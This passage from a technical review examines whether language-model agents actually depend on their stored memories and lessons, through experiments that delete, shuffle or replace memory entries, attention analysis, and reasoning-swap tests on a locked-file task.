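Zhang and colleagues tested whether ConMem stores the entries that users want, not whether it finds the memories that led an agent to act. They compared its choices with those of users who had marked 1,079 entries as worth storing or not. With Qwen3.8-Max, ConMem agreed with the users 75.16% of the time, but storing everything would have scored 72.2%. It rejected only 39.33% of the entries that users didn't want. The average of its accuracies on wanted and unwanted entries was 64.15%, below the 67.95% of MemoryBank, an older method.

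Zhang and colleagues introduced the auditor because two answers can differ for reasons unrelated to the entry. Accuracy fell to 55.05% without the auditor, so it seems risky to credit an entry with every improvement that appears alongside it. However, the auditor assesses only plausibility, based on reading the entry and both answers. Generating several answers without the entry would show directly how much answers vary on their own.

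### Repeated runs and access to the model

A developer who can rerun the agent can explain a single decision with five retrieved entries without any of these systems, because replaying all 32 combinations of entries is feasible, as with hard selection. Each run only has to produce the next action, so ten runs per combination take 320 short calls. The standard error of a probability estimated from ten runs is at most 0.16, which is enough to distinguish 0.9 from 0.2 but not 0.6 from 0.5. With many more entries, the developer can start with random masks, then test every combination of the few entries with the largest weights.

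These methods depend on what the developer saved when the agent acted. A replay needs the exact text and order of the memory entries, the rest of the prompt, the state of the tools and the model version. ContextCite also needs the probability of the original response, which some commercial services don't reveal. Without it, the developer has to estimate probabilities by counting actions over repeated runs.

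If an agent fails although the right entry was in its prompt, it may have overlooked the entry or misread it. Removing the entry leaves open which of these happened, but access to the model's internals can help. Hong, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement*, try to distinguish the two in two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their agents retrieve the record of one similar past task, divided into steps. The researchers first look for attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between positions in the text, that focus on the useful passage just before a key decision. They then record how strongly the five best heads attend to each step of the old record whenever the agent acts.

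In one failed household task, the agent opened the microwave when it should have heated a mug. The heads had attended to the right step, but its wording about opening the microwave was misleading, so the remedy is to correct the entry. In another failed task, the agent should have put bread on a countertop, but the heads barely attended to the step that described this. The remedy there is to make the relevant step stand out.

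Attention alone is weak evidence of influence, so Hong and colleagues also intervened. Switching off the highest-scoring heads removed most of the benefit of having a memory, while switching off random heads did little. With Qwen, they also removed the 20% of steps that had received the most attention, and performance clearly fell, whereas removing the 20% with the least attention had little effect. Both checks measure task performance over whole episodes, so they support the method on average. To check it for the mug decision, a developer would still have to rewrite the misleading step, replay the decision, and see whether the agent now heats the mug.

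## Do language model agents act on the memories they are given?

Replaying a decision with one memory entry rewritten can show whether the decision depended on that entry. A broader question is whether an agent's behaviour depends on the contents of its memory at all. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this dependence "experience faithfulness" in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. It is a property of the agent, not of an explanation, but it limits which explanations can be true. If an agent would have acted the same way with any other lesson in place of the one in its memory, even a sensible explanation that cites that lesson is wrong.

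### Trajectories and lessons

Zhao and colleagues study agents whose language model never changes, so the agents improve only by storing and retrieving experience. The agents store two kinds of entries. A raw trajectory records every observation and action from a past task in order. A condensed lesson is a short piece of advice that a language model has distilled from such records, for example to look up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous.

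The study covers four published designs:

| Design | What the agent retrieves | When the memory changes |
|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | trajectories and lessons | fixed before the test |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | past solutions and a running sheet of tips | after each task |
| ReasoningBank | lessons only | after each task |
| G-Memory | trajectories and lessons, shared by a team of agents | after each task |

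The paper's abstract mentions 13 language models, but its description of the set-up mentions 10. The paper names 13, of which six are commercial (including GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Pro) and seven are versions of Qwen3. Each design ran with only some of these models. The nine environments include simulated household chores, online shopping, other websites, mathematics and four sets of knowledge questions.

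Zhao and colleagues altered one kind of memory entry after retrieval, left the other kind unchanged, and measured how many tasks the agents still solved.

| Alteration | To trajectories | To lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | delete the whole section | delete the whole section |
| Empty | keep the heading, delete the steps | keep the heading, delete the advice |
| Shuffle | put the steps in random order | not used |
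| Irrelevant | insert trajectories from unrelated tasks | insert generic remarks, such as that literature has various genres |
| Corrupt | not used | damage key parts of the text |
| Filler | not used | insert strings of symbols |

Altering trajectories usually lowered success a lot, while altering lessons usually made little difference. The clearest published figures are for G-Memory with Qwen3-235B-A22B on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores with 134 tasks. The task counts here were calculated from the percentages.

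| What Zhao and colleagues altered | Success | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.4% | 105 |
| Trajectories supplied by people, made irrelevant | 47.8% | 64 |
| The agents' own trajectories, emptied | 71.6% | 96 |
| Lessons, replaced with filler | 77.6% | 104 |

The agents completed one fewer task when symbols replaced every lesson. The drop of 41 tasks in the second row is far too large to be chance. The drop of nine in the third row could be chance, because two scores on 134 tasks can easily differ by 5 percentage points by luck.

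Part of the contrast may come from how the memories were altered. In the paper's example of an irrelevant trajectory, a question about the birthplace of Clara Novello's father leads to searches for two mathematicians and then to the answer "yes". An agent that imitates this will do worse than one with no example, which Li and Janson call spoofing. A remark about literary genres, by contrast, gives the agent nothing harmful to imitate. The printed example of a corrupted lesson is also mild, since error markers replace a few words and a reader can still follow most of the advice.

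This can't be the whole explanation, because deleting the trajectories also lowered success on most tasks, while deleting the lessons hardly affected it. But the agent may not need both kinds of entry. ExpeL draws its lessons and trajectories from the same pool of past runs, so a trajectory may demonstrate what a lesson recommends. Altering only the lessons would then have no effect even if the agent had used them, as in the example of the two rocks and the bottle.

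### When meaningless text works as well as a lesson

Testing ReasoningBank avoids this problem, because it stores no trajectories that could make up for the lessons. Before each task, it retrieves the three lessons that best match the request and puts them in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank with Gemini-2.5-Flash on four groups of WebArena tasks, in which the agent uses realistic copies of an online shop, a shop's management pages, a discussion forum and a map service.

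Deleting the lessons lowered success in all four groups. Replacing their content with irrelevant remarks or symbols barely changed success and sometimes raised it slightly. Gemini-3-Pro and two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

The agent does better with a section of lessons in its prompt, but the content of the lessons has little effect on its average performance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from surface features, such as the presence of a block of text. Telling the model that its prompt contains relevant experience may lead it to work more methodically, though nobody has tested this.

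This makes it harder to explain a decision by removing memories, because when deleting a lesson changes the agent's action here, the lesson's advice is often not the reason. The remedy is to replace the lesson with filler of the same length and leave the heading in place.

It also changes how to read claims that lessons work. *ReasoningBank*, the paper that introduced the design, reports that it consistently outperforms memories that store raw trajectories. Google Research's summary of the work, also titled *ReasoningBank*, says the comparison was with an agent without memory, one that stores trajectories and one that stores workflows. None of these agents had a memory full of symbols, so ReasoningBank could score best even if the content of its lessons accounts for little of the gain.

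Small differences in these scores may be due to chance. The paper lists both a sampling temperature of 0.7 for ReasoningBank, which makes the model's output partly random, and greedy decoding, which would make it deterministic. If the agent used the temperature of 0.7, its score would vary a little from run to run, even with the same lessons.

### What a steady success rate can hide

Experience faithfulness is defined by changes in behaviour, but Zhao and colleagues mainly measure success. An agent's decisions can change while its score stays the same, as with the Doom agent.

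Lessons can even change which tasks an agent solves without changing its average success rate. Suppose an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks without lessons. If adding lessons makes it solve ten tasks it had failed and fail ten it had solved, it still solves 70, although the outcomes of 20 tasks have changed.

Zhao and colleagues collected cases in which the ReasoningBank agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them, and sorted the failures into three types: the agent drifted from the user's request towards a task that the lessons implied, relied on assumptions from the lessons that didn't fit the current page, or jumped to a conclusion without checking. Drifting accounted for 61% to 87% of these failures in the two Qwen3 models. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, the failures were spread more evenly across the three types.

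In one case, the user asks how much refund to expect, including shipping, for an order cancelled in 2022. When given lessons, the agent notes that "Memory Item 3" advises against opening an order's details if the total is already visible. It reports $2,126.32 without looking further, and the run counts as a failure. Without lessons, it opens an order's details, finds $350.42 plus $15.00 for shipping, and reports $365.42, which counts as a success. The agent with lessons cited the relevant one when it skipped the step, so it was at least not obviously ignoring its memory.

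The same case is a reason to distrust the success labels. Another example in the paper involves an order with the same number and total, placed on 17 May 2023. Nobody could have cancelled that order in 2022, so the "successful" answer appears to be wrong. A language model judged the outcomes in the ReasoningBank tests, and it seems to have overlooked the date.

In another case, the user asks for the most recent order still being processed, and the agent with lessons reports a cancelled one. The agent never mentions a lesson in its printed reasoning. The only evidence that memory caused the error is that a run without lessons answered correctly.

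That is weak evidence, as Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, show by measuring rescued and ruined tasks separately. They run an agent three times without memory and take the majority outcome for each task. Let $B_i = 1$ if the agent usually solves task $i$ and 0 if it usually fails, and let $M_i$ be the outcome with memory. Then

$$\text{Gain} = \Pr(M_i = 1 \mid B_i = 0), \qquad \text{Regression} = \Pr(M_i = 0 \mid B_i = 1)$$

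When run again without memory, the agent failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solves, so any single failure with memory could be normal variation between runs.

Lee and colleagues then took 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory, and asked a language model to compare each with a successful run and find where the two diverged. The model traced 184 of the failures (52%) to a memory entry that the agent had followed. In 70 of these, the entry was wrong. In the others, the agent applied a valid entry where it didn't belong, misused it, or overlooked a better one. The designs tested included ExpeL, with 49 of 101 failures traced to an entry, and ReasoningBank, with 37 of 78.

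In one case, an ExpeL agent failed a household task that it could do without memory, because it followed a rule that the task is finished once an object is beside a lit lamp. A model had derived this rule from a run that contradicts it.

A model that reads two records can judge only whether a lesson plausibly explains the difference, so the 52% is less reliable than a count from replays would be. Still, these agents seem to act on their lessons fairly often, and sometimes to do worse as a result. Zhao and colleagues' averages are compatible with this if helpful and harmful lessons roughly cancel out. ExpeL raised the average over Lee and colleagues' eight test suites only slightly, from 79.5 without memory to 80.3, but it raised the score on science experiments from 83.7 to 91.9 and lowered the score on one set of crafting tasks from 56.3 to 51.0.

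If average success is the same with real lessons as with filler, the lessons may have no effect, or they may help on some tasks and hurt on others. To tell which, the experimenter can count how often a task's outcome differs between real lessons and filler. If outcomes differ no more often than they do between two runs with the same lessons, the content had no detectable effect on success. If they differ much more often, the content matters, regardless of the average.

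Even an agent's answer to a single question is sometimes too coarse to show a memory's influence. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*, study agents that rely on memories that no longer apply, such as driving habits from the United States on a British road. They found that the agents' answers often did not reveal the problem. Their method puts a question about a changed situation after the remembered examples and measures how far the model's internal state moves before it answers. When the model chooses between two answers, movement in one particular direction corresponds to a change in its preference, even if that change is too small to alter the answer. Probabilities have the same advantage over a yes-or-no test of sufficiency.

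### Why lessons might have so little effect

Zhao and colleagues propose vague or ill-fitting lessons as one of three causes. A lesson such as "look up the exact name" may only recommend what the model would do anyway. Poor writing can't be the whole problem, though. In ExpeL, the model that acts also writes the lessons, so larger models should write better ones. But the larger Qwen3 models were as insensitive to changes in their lessons as the smaller ones.

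Another proposed cause is that the model favours its recent context. Zhao and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each section of the prompt contributed to the agent's output. Lessons scored low, trajectories moderately, and the record of the current task highest, especially in the later layers of the network.

But they measured this only at the agent's final action. A lesson about where to start would have had its effect many steps earlier, and by the end that effect would be part of the record of the current task. The gradient would then attribute the final action to the record rather than to the lesson. Measuring influence only on the final state of a recurrent memory has the same problem.

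The remaining cause applies to knowledge questions, where the model may already know enough to do without its memory. Zhao and colleagues tested ExpeL on 100 questions from each of two datasets whose questions require combining several facts. These are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the correct one:

| Dataset and model | Unaltered | Trajectories altered | Lessons altered |
|---|---|---|---|
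| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-32B | 62 | 63 to 65 | 63 to 65 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-14B | 60 | 55 to 60 | 56 to 60 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-32B | 48 | 43 to 47 | 44 to 47 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B | 37 | 41 to 42 | 34 to 44 |

Here even the trajectories made no consistent difference. On MuSiQue, all seven alterations lowered the larger model's score but six raised the smaller model's, which looks like noise. With 100 questions, however, a real effect of 5 points would be hard to detect.

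The table also has no row for an agent without any experience. Each alteration left the other kind of entry in place, so the results don't distinguish a model that needs no memory from one that can work with either kind alone. Emptying both kinds at once would distinguish them.

None of the alterations tests whether the agent would follow different advice, which may be the most useful thing to know about a lesson. Filler and irrelevant remarks don't recommend any action. If the original lesson only confirms what the agent would do anyway, replacing it with symbols won't change the agent's behavior, even if the agent obeys every lesson it gets. Substituting a lesson that recommends the opposite action would show whether the agent obeys. Zhao and colleagues describe reversing causal relations as one way to corrupt a lesson, but the example they print only damages the wording.

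### Reasoning between the memory and the action

Most of these agents write out their reasoning before they act, so a memory can affect the action either directly or by changing the reasoning. *Computation, Not Memory* separates these two effects by swapping the reasoning between histories in which a file starts out locked and histories in which it starts out unlocked.

The full results also cover the histories in which the file was unlocked. These are the numbers of pairs in which the agent moved the file:

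| History | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B, of 114 pairs | Qwen3.5-9B, of 104 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked | locked | 0 | 0 |
| locked | unlocked | 43 | 41 |
| unlocked | locked | at most 2 | at most 2 |
| unlocked | unlocked | 45 | 41 |

In Qwen3-8B, changing the history and the reasoning together raises the number of moves from 0 to 45. Changing only the reasoning raises it to 43, and changing only the history raises it to at most 2. Nearly all of the history's influence on the action therefore passes through the reasoning the agent writes.

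When the researchers edited only the statements about the lock in the agent's reasoning, the move changed in just one pair, so the sentences that state the remembered fact were not what mattered most. The action seems to follow the plan the agent reaches at the end of its reasoning. An agent's citation of a memory may therefore be true and still have little to do with the action that follows.

Written reasoning that controls an agent's action in an easy task may not control it in a harder one. In a harder version of this task, an event switched the lock partway through and the agent had to work out the new state. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 98 of 303 pairs. With its own reasoning it did so in 7, and with reasoning written for the other history in 12. Reasoning made this agent more cautious, but which history the reasoning described made little difference.

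### Checking an explanation that cites a lesson

Suppose the agent with the refund question explains that it did not open the order's details because of lesson 3. Zhao and colleagues' averages are a reason to doubt such statements, but they don't settle whether this one is true. To test it, a developer can restore the prompt as it was just before that step and put three different texts in the lesson's place: the original, filler of the same length, and advice to open the details. The agent has to write new reasoning each time. After enough runs, the developer can compare how often it opens the details. These invented figures show three possible outcomes:

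| Text in place of lesson 3 | The lesson decided it | The agent would have done it anyway | The agent ignores the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, against opening | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Filler | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| Advice to open | 90% | 90% | 25% |

The middle outcome is the easiest to misread. The agent responds to the content of its lessons, so by this measure it has experience faithfulness. But lesson 3 made almost no difference to this decision, because the agent would probably have skipped the details without it. An explanation that cites the lesson would describe advice that agreed with the agent's choice without producing it.

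The developer has to alter the lessons one at a time as well as together. Zhao and colleagues changed all the retrieved entries of a given kind at once, up to six trajectories for one question set. If success falls after such a change, we know that something in those entries mattered, but not which entry.

### Keeping only part of the context

Agents also lose part of their memory in ordinary use, because the software around them shortens the prompt. For example, the standard chat formats of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 delete the reasoning from earlier turns before each new turn. This is a kind of sufficiency test, since the agent has to continue with what remains.

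*Computation, Not Memory* measures the effect of deleting all of an agent's earlier reasoning and replies. The observations and commands always stay in the prompt, so the agent can in principle work out again which files are locked. Over episodes of eight turns, the deletion made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B as long as it could reason afresh at each step. The share of its attempts that touched a locked file changed by half a percentage point, which is within the margin of error. When the model did no reasoning at all, the share was 22.8%.

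Over sixteen turns, the agent broke the rule in 4.6% of its attempts when its context left out its earlier reasoning, and in 1.7% when the reasoning was included. The context without that reasoning had looked sufficient in a short test, but it was less so over the longer run.

The choice of measure matters here too, because counting only violations would miss how much of its job the agent did. When Qwen3.5-9B had to act without reasoning afresh, restoring its old reasoning cut violations from 9.75 to 1.25 per 100 decisions, about as few as when it reasoned at each step. But with its old reasoning restored, it safely moved only 24 files, compared with 67 for the agent that reasoned at each step and kept none of its old reasoning.

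Outdated notes can also cause mistakes. The researchers selected 75 moments at which an earlier reply correctly described a file as unlocked, and then announced that its lock had been switched. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 cases when its earlier replies were kept in the prompt and in 10 when they were cut. So this agent acted on the content of a short written note, unlike many of the agents in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The note may have had more influence because it named a particular file and its state, whereas many distilled lessons offer only general advice.

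Fresh reasoning helped, but Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 21 of the 75 cases with its notes in place. In all 21, the file had been switched at least once before, and the agent concluded from its history that the file was unlocked. Numbering the announcements roughly halved these errors.

Finally, the researchers gave each model a correct table of every file's lock status just before it acted. When asked directly, the models reported the locks almost perfectly. But Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 32% of its attempts, compared with 49% without the table and 6% with its own reasoning, and it often moved files that the table listed as locked. An agent can therefore fail to act on the decisive fact even when its shortened context contains that fact and the model can repeat it.
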